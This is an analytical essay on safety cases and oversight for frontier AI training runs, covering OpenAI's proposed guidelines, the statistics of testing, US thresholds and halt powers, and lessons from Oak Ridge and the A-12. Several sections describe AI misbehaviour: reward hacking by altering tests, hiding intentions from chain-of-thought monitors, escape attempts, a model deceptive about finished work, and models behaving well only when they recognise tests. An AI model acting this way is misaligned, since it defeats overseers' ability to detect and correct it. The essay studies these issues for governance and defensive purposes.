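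Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developers intend. The guidelines focus mainly on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A coding model might alter the test that checks its program, and if the grader gives it full marks, training makes the trick more common. The developer would have to show that people and software had searched the training tasks for such loopholes, fixed the faulty tasks and adjusted the graders to penalize cheating. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts. If they did, a model could raise its score by leaving bad intentions out of the text, and the people monitoring it would lose a useful warning.

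For containment, the developer would have to show that several layers of security separate a model in training from outside systems. OpenAI recommends that staff continually test these barriers by attacking them with partly trained versions of the model, after analyzing whether that is safe. It also recommends keeping records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter later.

The monitoring has to catch as much known misbehavior as possible, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time allowed. A monitor that catches nearly all misbehavior will also raise many false alarms. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and misbehaves in 100 of them, and the monitor catches 99 percent of the bad tasks but also flags 0.1 percent of the good ones. Staff would get about 1,100 alerts a day, of which 99 would be real. In August OpenAI expected its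 teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If each alert took 30 minutes, a day's alerts would take about 550 hours. Monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computation that the monitored models use. A developer in a hurry would therefore have two reasons to make the monitor less sensitive, and reviewers should ask whether it has done so.

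Developers use models to write training data and grade other models, so a misaligned model can affect its successors. In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks that developers be able to trace all such uses and remove the effects, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

### Who could stop a run

Before executives see a safety case, another staff member looks for flaws in its argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes up both in a dissent. The training team must respond to the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run, whereas a lone objector would be outvoted under a supermajority rule.

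However, all these reviewers work for the company that wants the run, and two of the three lead its research. OpenAI would also hold the executives in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to demand a better case, but also to keep incidents off the record. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff so that it does not rest with one level of management. He would also count any harmful intent or attempt by a model as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks the attempt or the model gives up for tactical reasons, so a run with 50 blocked escape attempts could not be recorded as having no incidents.

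An approval could lapse if staff found a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, and the developer would then have to immediately begin its plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find out what in the training caused it, and the developer would publish the findings once the investigation ended. The leaders of a secret government project could adopt all of this procedure except publishing the findings.

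Bu reports that internal overseers such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could read the safety cases and that auditors would get enough access to check them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of November 18, makes weaker commitments. It describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It allows for further review by an internal advisory group and then by the committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but doesn't require it.

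On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose outside assessments would complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the terms weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some findings from an earlier pilot, according to the Hindustan Times article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Assessors of a classified project might not be allowed to say that anything had been removed.

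By November OpenAI had also built the approval into its software. Its Control Room system gives each research job an identifier, and the program that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. After someone decides to stop a job, the model stops returning answers within 35 seconds. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, frontier models cannot run until it recovers, so the default is to stop, as with a gate that requires proof of safety. Control Room can verify that somebody approved a case, but not that the case is sound. If thousands of jobs need one, the executives will not have time to read them all, and many approvals could be based on a standard form.

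### Why a training run is harder to defend than a release

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, researchers at York, start from the meaning "safety case" has in older industries. They tie it to deployment, so the system must be "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". An aircraft maker can point to a finished design and the conditions in which it will fly, but a training run keeps changing the system to give it abilities it doesn't yet have. Buhl and colleagues define safety cases more widely. They say developers should explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count training as development.

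The wider definition allows a safety case for training but does not supply the evidence for one. OpenAI's proposal adopts the structured argument, the audit and the named executives who are accountable for the result. But it has no equivalent of reactor designers' failure records, and its operating context does not stay fixed during the review.

Part of the evidence for a safety case has to come from smaller runs. Suppose one run produced a model that took unauthorized actions in 0.4 percent of its tasks, and a run ten times as large produced a model that did so in 0.1 percent. If the rate keeps falling fourfold with each tenfold increase in size, it will be 0.025 percent after the next one. But a larger run may produce a model that finds loopholes the smaller models missed, and the earlier results would not show this.

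Newer models don't always behave better. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the newer model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A safety case that assumed alignment would improve with each version would have been wrong. OpenAI found the problem through internal tests of the trained model, and those tests can't be run before training.

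OpenAI would require documentation to continue a training run as well as to start one, so developers can forecast a shorter stretch of training at a time. If they stop after every tenth of a run, they need to predict only the next tenth. At each stop, they can also test the current model and use it to attack the safeguards. This schedule requires nine extra reviews, which would add almost four weeks to the run if each took three days.

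### Inability, safeguards and trust

A developer can argue that a model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Most safety cases for advanced models will need a combination of these arguments.

An inability argument for a training run has to hold for every version of the model the run produces, so it needs both tests of the current version and a forecast of how much the run will raise the model's abilities. Such an argument can still work for harms far beyond what today's models can do, but it no longer works for hacking.

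An argument from safeguards assumes that the model may misbehave. Its main evidence comes from staged attacks, in which people or strong models try to get past the barriers while testers count the escapes and the alerts. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. Testers can also replay old incidents. When OpenAI did this with a small set of cases from internal use, a new monitoring system caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and staff judged everything it missed to be of low severity. A replay is good evidence that the monitor can recognize known tricks, but not that it would catch new ones from a stronger model.

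OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less if the layers fail for the same reasons. If a model escapes containment once in 100 attempts and the monitor independently misses one escape in 100, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If one escape in ten uses a method that also disables the monitor, both fail about once in 900 attempts. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in one layer may well be good at finding them in the other, so the safety case needs tests in which the attacker has to beat containment and the monitor at once.

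OpenAI leans on safeguards during training because it is less sure then that a model is aligned. As a model gets wider access, the case has to rely more on trust, the claim that it would behave well even where it could do harm. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining claims of this kind:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them to try.
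3. Models have not tried during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will use training data, partly trained models, records of flagged behavior and its own tests. A clean record from internal use is weak evidence unless someone would have noticed misbehavior, so it depends on the claim about detection. Detection depends on models writing out their reasoning in a form people can follow, which they may not continue to do. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired this autumn had warned inside the company that new designs could make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings during training, which could provide evidence that does not depend on what a model writes.

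### How many clean trials are enough

As in the intrusion example, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, testers therefore need about 30,000 failure-free trials. If the model fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 63,000.

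At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that did a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. Testers would need three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure a day. If each trial was an eight-hour task and 10,000 copies of the model worked around the clock, the tests would take 100 days. Whether 100 failures a day are tolerable depends on the harm. False statements about finished work would be a nuisance at that rate, but break-ins would be a disaster.

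The trials must also be independent. Suppose the testers reach 30,000 trials by running 300 tasks 100 times each. If a model's failures depend mostly on the task, so that it nearly always fails on some and never on others, the repeats add almost no information. The testers then have closer to 300 independent trials, which can only support a limit of about 1 percent.

Training makes the problem worse because test results apply only to the version tested. If reviewers want the same assurance at each of ten stops during a training run, testers need 300,000 trials in total without a failure.

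### Models that recognize tests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that tests are a fair sample of the work the model will do. A model that recognizes tests and holds back breaks this assumption. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models notice they are being tested and set the levels at which such awareness blocks the run.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then only the tests it fails to recognize provide evidence about its real failure rate. If it recognizes a share *r* of the *n* tests, the upper limit on that rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/((1 − *r*)*n*).

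| Share of tests recognized | Informative trials in 30,000 | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures | Failures per day at a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 50 percent | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| 90 percent | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit | No limit |

If the model recognizes half the tests, the testers can compensate by running twice as many. If it recognizes 99 percent, they would need three million tests to support the original claim, and if it recognizes all of them, no number of tests is enough.

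The testers also have to estimate the share, and a model can recognize a test without saying so. If developers trained the model to stop mentioning tests, the measured share would fall, but the real share might stay the same. Tests that closely copy real work are harder to recognize, which is one advantage of replaying tasks from internal use. But a developer cannot safely make every test realistic. A convincing test of whether a model would attack a real company needs a target that looks like one, and in July the target was an actual company.

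### What an incomplete case is worth

Reviewers also have to allow for mistakes in the argument itself. Suppose a developer presents a case that appears to meet Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million a year, and the reviewers are 99 percent sure that its reasoning is sound. If they would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if the reasoning is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. To bring the risk down to the limit, they would need to be at least 99.99 percent sure of the reasoning. Nobody could honestly claim that much confidence in an argument about a model that does not exist yet. Engineers have been wrong about simpler machines, including Britain's Nimrod aircraft, which had a signed safety case.

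Mowshowitz accepts much of this criticism but still supports the proposal. He calls the guidelines a good list to aim for but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular that a developer could address every danger on a list and still miss one that only the next model will discover. Even so, he thinks a company that fully carried out the guidelines would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

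His position is sensible as long as the people who approve a run treat the case as incomplete. A partial case states assumptions that later evidence can overturn. If a developer has written that a run is acceptable because a particular safeguard works, a flaw in that safeguard gives staff a definite reason to stop. A developer with only a general belief in its safeguards could fix the flaw and continue.

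OpenAI would require structured documentation before training continues, and treats a true safety case as something to work toward. A run could therefore continue even though everyone involved knows the documents don't prove it is safe. The danger is that approval will imply more safety than the evidence supports. Requiring documentation may still be the best a company can do in 2026. A legislature that copied this arrangement for a state AGI project would have to decide whether the project must stop when its documents fall short of a safety case. If the law left that decision to the project's leaders, they could comply by submitting whatever they were able to write.

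Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed requiring such reviews whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of December 1. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), together with other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model, which OpenAI finds gets harder as models become more capable.

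Perplexity is an awkward choice for a gate on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which developers improve largely through reinforcement learning. A model could become much more capable during a run without getting closer to a threshold based on perplexity alone. Perplexity values are also hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

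## A classified threshold set by the National Security Agency

The US government already has a classified threshold for powerful AI models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks. Its threshold does not control any training run, but a state AGI project would also need someone to choose thresholds, and the order is an example of security officials doing so in secret.

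### What the order does

Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and gave agencies 60 days to carry out the provisions on frontier models. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for advanced cyber abilities. The NSA Director sets the threshold after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but the order gives none of them a veto.

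A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

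Participation is voluntary. Companies that take part do not have to submit a safety case, and the order does not make release depend on the test results. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The administration gave up little by including that statement because, as Just Security points out, it could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from Congress.

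The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. It applies to models that private companies plan to release, and it does not require a developer to stop training. In August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

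The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models would also attract attackers.

### What became public

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but would not describe it. The benchmark and threshold are classified, though the framework itself is not. An official said this did not oblige the White House to broadcast the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would learn the details.

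Some details of the framework leaked the next day. People who had attended White House briefings told Axios that it covered closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. It excluded open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the framework would limit employees' access to the model, keep the model in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, which makes it harder to know who would be accountable for a mistake.

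On August 12, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration had not identified the models likely to qualify or explained when testing would begin. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

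There is a good argument for keeping part of the threshold secret. Campus Technology notes that detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. A columnist in Semafor's *View* adds that knowing early what new models can do could help the government with cyber attack and defense, and that it would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. Secret tests are also harder to cheat on, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

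These arguments justify hiding the test questions and results, but not the whole procedure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where the government has published thresholds such as encryption key length for decades while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore tell whether the rules applied to them. The NSA could similarly publish a rough screen based on computation or a general description of dangerous abilities, and keep the tests secret.

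According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the NSA's threshold, and the public had no chance to comment on it. Under the NSA's arrangement, developers see neither the threshold nor the test questions. In a state AGI project, the builders would need to know the threshold to plan their work, but they should not see the test questions, because their program would benefit if the model did well on them.

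### Controls outside the framework

While agencies were still writing the voluntary framework, the administration used other powers to restrict models. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. By De Mooy's count, Anthropic's frontier models were unavailable for 19 days. A Harvard Law Review essay questions the legal basis for the controls, partly because the department had rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights.

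Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By July 8, the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly regard the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. It also warns that a president could use secret criteria to favor an ally's company or punish a critic.

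Both episodes are good evidence that companies comply under pressure. Neither shows how well the NSA's threshold works, because both ended before the framework was complete. They also show that officials can stop a model without publishing a threshold or the evidence that the model was dangerous. In a state project, leaders with that much discretion could also let a dangerous model continue.

### What the government requires of AI it uses itself

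Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the use of AI in national security. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with law and policy.

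NSPM-11 is closer to a state project's situation than the executive order is, because it applies to the government's own use of AI. But its wording on controllability does not set a threshold. One agency might call a model controllable if staff can shut it down, while another might require tests in which the model tries to prevent a shutdown. "Designed to be" is also weaker than "shown to be", since a vendor can describe the design without proving that it works. NSPM-11 also encourages wider access for national security staff, which is a form of scaling that a state project's gate would block until someone had made the safety case for it.

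The memorandum also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI. Better security makes it harder for a rival to steal a model but does not make the model less likely to misbehave.

### Computation, capability and risk

Officials can state a threshold as an amount of training computation, a measured capability or an estimated level of risk. Each goes out of date for a different reason.

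The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier AI, sets its threshold for covered models at 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reviewers can check the figure after a run from hardware records, but better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

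Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem. As more developers can afford 10²⁶ operations, the rule will cover models that are no longer unusual or particularly dangerous. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the threshold at least every two years and may raise it but not lower it. The Under Secretary could therefore exempt harmless models but not add dangerous ones that needed less computation.

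A measured capability, such as the NSA's cyber benchmark, is closer to what officials worry about. Suppose the threshold is success on five of ten practice networks, and a model manages four. Six months later, someone gives it better software and it manages six. The model has crossed the threshold without further training, so testers must retest old models as new tools appear. The test can also become so easy that every new model succeeds on all ten networks, and then the score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

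The leaked "state-of-the-art" standard would also go out of date, because it rises as models improve. If the best model breaks into six networks this year and next year's best breaks into nine, a new model that breaks into six will no longer be state of the art, even though it can still break into the same networks. Exempting that model would be safe only if defenders had fixed the weaknesses it exploits. They might have, since the executive order created a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws, but somebody would have to check.

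An estimate of risk combines the model's abilities with how people will use it and how well others can defend themselves, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with the model, independently of the others. With 1,000 approved users, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000. With a million users, it is nearly 10 percent. An agency that gave the model to many more staff would therefore need a new estimate.

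Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The text gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. Inflation will make the damage threshold stricter. At 3 percent a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $740 million in today's money. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds, but not the damage threshold.

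The bill's standard for acceptable risk would be especially easy to misuse in a state project. It requires enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. If officials believed a model had a 1 percent chance of preventing a war that would kill a million people, they could count that as 10,000 lives saved on average. They could then accept a 10 percent chance that the model kills 50,000 people, an average of 5,000 deaths. People who believe the nation's survival depends on getting AGI first could justify almost any risk this way, so a state project needs a separate upper limit on risk that no expected benefit can override.

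It also needs all three units: computation for the gate before training, capability tests during training, and a risk estimate for deciding what the model may do afterwards.

### When the government could halt a model

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress by mid-October. The bill uses nearly the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act but gives a judge, rather than the Commerce Secretary, the power to halt a model.

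| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies a halt | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Must the risk be imminent? | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the harm | Weapons, serious unsupervised misconduct or loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
| Who orders the halt | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
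| When a court gets involved | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Before the order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

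The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the model keep running until a judge agreed to stop it. The FRONTIER Act therefore offers more protection against a model that is already causing harm, while Anthropic's draft offers more against an official who wants to punish a company, which matters to a company that lost 19 days to an order in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

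Either bill would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. That may be soon enough if a model is slowly helping someone design a weapon, but not if it is breaking into computers. OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds of a decision, so a law like this would be a backup for the developer's own controls.

Both bills require proof of danger rather than proof of safety, but the FRONTIER Act has a lower threshold for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, notes that a developer would have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if nobody was harmed. The government would therefore learn of small incidents before it had the power to act on them. A state project could use the same sequence if its board withdrew approval after a series of small incidents.

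The FRONTIER Act would do little to restrain a government project. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Several of its duties also apply only to developers with large revenues, and a government program might have no revenue. A contractor could qualify as a developer, but risks from lawful federal work on its model might still not count. Congress would need a separate law to restrain the government's project.

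The FRONTIER Act also lets companies set many of their own capability thresholds. Large developers would publish their risk thresholds, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for their frameworks, and the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft, similarly relied on published frameworks and third-party audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

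Other proposals would give different officials the power to halt a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). As of September, Senate negotiators were considering a power to block the release of unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court, but had published no text (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October.

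### Who should set thresholds in a state project

A state project could leave the thresholds to its own program office, the agency that will use the system, an independent board or the legislature. The speeds in this comparison are rough estimates.

| Threshold-setter | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Time to revise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program office | Knows the model best | Wants to keep building | Days | To the project's leaders |
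| User agency | Knows the threats and intended uses | Wants the finished system | Weeks | To the president and congressional committees |
| Independent board | Depends on its members and staff | Lowest if its jobs and funds do not depend on the project | Weeks or months | To Congress |
| Legislature | Limited on technical matters | May favor local jobs or a party's priorities | Years | To voters |

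The program office has the best technical claim to set the threshold. Its engineers would be the first to notice that a test had become too easy or that a new training method had made computation a poor guide. Outsiders might choose a threshold that nobody could measure. But a low threshold would interrupt the engineers' work, so they would have a reason to find problems with it and to overlook problems with a high one.

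The agency that uses a model may know things its builders do not. The NSA, for example, can use classified knowledge of how foreign governments attack networks to judge whether a model's abilities would matter in practice. Under the executive order, when the NSA designates a company's model as covered, the government gets a chance to examine it early, so a low threshold gives the agency more access. But in a state project, a low threshold would delay a tool the NSA wanted to use, so the NSA could be more lenient than it might be with companies' models.

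The NSA Director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) warns that nobody outside the agencies could correct a mistake. The agency could cover a harmless model and delay it needlessly, or miss a dangerous one. The memo proposes that federally funded research centers test the models and report whether each one is above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The Director would still make the final decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

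These centers would be independent of AI companies, which do not fund them, but less independent in a state AGI project, because the Pentagon sponsors them and might also own or use the model. The Commerce Department is another source of expertise. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If Commerce did not run the project, its testers would have less reason to want the model approved.

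The members of an independent board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes do not need the model to succeed, so they can listen to the engineers and the user agency without having to accept either's preferred threshold. But the board would still depend on the builders for much of its information. It could also be too cautious, because critics would blame it for a disaster but might never notice the benefits lost by delaying a model.

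Congress has the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, though it is badly placed to choose test scores. Expertise in computer science does not qualify anyone to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable. A statute would also be harder to reverse than an executive order. President Biden issued his main order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

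Putting thresholds into law makes them slower to change. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary's changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If a problem appeared just after a two-year review, the threshold could stay wrong for two and a half years unless the Under Secretary acted sooner, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

Dividing the job would avoid the worst of these problems. Congress would set the maximum acceptable risk in the law that created the project, and the board would translate it into limits on computation and capability. The program office and the user agency would propose tests and supply evidence, but would not choose the limits. The board could lower a threshold immediately when new evidence showed that models were more dangerous than expected. Before raising one, it would have to give Congress its reasons and wait,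 perhaps for 60 days. If the reasons were classified, it could give them to the committees that oversee secret programs. The project might lose two months whenever a threshold was too strict, but its leaders could not loosen one just before a training run.

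## Secrecy that hid hazards at Oak Ridge and trouble in the A-12 program

A board can refuse a dangerous training run only if its members see the evidence of danger. Secret programs usually follow a need-to-know rule, which gives people only the information their own jobs require. In two American weapons programs, this rule kept evidence from people who could have used it. The staff at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, handled uranium during the Second World War without knowing how little of it could start a chain reaction. In the Navy's A-12 aircraft program, the Pentagon's own cost experts could not see the cost reports, and some managers who could see them kept quiet.

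### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project designed its bombs at Los Alamos and enriched uranium for them at Oak Ridge. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. If too much uranium-235 collects in one place, a reaction can start by itself and give off enough radiation to kill people nearby. Oak Ridge's managers knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and most of the workers knew even less. The Army wanted everything the scientists at Los Alamos had learned to stay there.

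The physicist Richard Feynman recounts in *Los Alamos From Below* that Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going there despite the Army's objections. Segrè saw workers wheeling around a container of green uranium solution. When he learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way, he asked whether it would explode. The question alarmed the staff, and the Army concluded that nobody should have told them anything.

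The Army had considered the danger and reasoned that the plant would never hold the 20 or so kilograms of purified uranium that a bomb needed. A modern safety case would call this an inability argument. Its premise was false because water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman says that uranium in water needs less than a tenth as much to start a reaction, then corrects himself to a hundredth. Even at a tenth, 2 kilograms would be enough. The people who stored the uranium at Oak Ridge had never heard of slow neutrons, and the Los Alamos physicists who knew about them didn't know how it was stored.

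J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had Segrè inspect the whole plant while two groups calculated safe quantities. Feynman, whose group worked on dry powder in boxes, took the results to Oak Ridge. He found that Segrè had noticed boxes piled up in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. An inspector who judged each room separately could have approved both and missed the danger from neutrons passing through the wall between them.

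The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The remedies were simply to keep the boxes apart and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers designed a new plant meant to ensure that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. When Feynman came back to review the design, he couldn't read the blueprints, so he pointed to a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. By luck, he had found an exception the engineers had missed.

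Feynman told this story decades later, in a talk full of anecdotes in which he comes out well, so the dialogue is probably not exact. Explore Oak Ridge, a local visitor site, dates his mission to 1944 and places it at the Y-12 plant, but it may simply be repeating his account. *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, an official history column from the Y-12 National Security Complex, mentions two other Oak Ridge sites that ran chain-reaction experiments before 1950. That fits his claim that the staff learned to work out the limits for themselves, but it does not confirm his visit. The physics is not in doubt, so the hazard was real regardless of who first noticed it.

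### An analyst who arrived late

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft for Navy carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988, with a price ceiling of $4.78 billion, and agreed to pay any costs above it. The A-12 was a special access program, a classified program with stricter limits on access than its classification level alone requires.

Gary Christle ran the Pentagon office that checked cost reports on large contracts. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) says that the office often spotted problems before the armed services reported them, but that classification kept it from reviewing the A-12. Abba worked for Christle and admired him, so he may overrate the office, but other records confirm that Christle had no access. The A-12's cost reports were already in the Pentagon, because the Navy sent them every quarter to the Office of the Secretary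 of Defense, which stored them under special access rules (Department of Defense Inspector General, *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program*, 1991).

In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. Christle's office got access on March 26, 1990. Within a day or two, he had compared the A-12's figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage and concluded that development would cost at least $1 billion more than the ceiling.

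Navy officials called Christle's presentation "compelling" but pointed out that he had only just seen the data. John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, later told investigators that he had considered Christle a "new kid on the block". Christle was new to the program only because the access rules had kept him out, so those rules also made his warning easier to dismiss.

Betti asked the companies' executives about costs instead. McDonnell Douglas expected to stay under the ceiling, and General Dynamics thought any overrun would be small enough to absorb. On April 17 Betti passed the companies' views to Cheney but left out his own staff's conclusion, and nine days later Cheney assured Congress that the program was doing well. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the companies admitted that development would exceed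 the ceiling by more than they could absorb. Cheney ended the program in January 1991, after the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to *Naval Aviation* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

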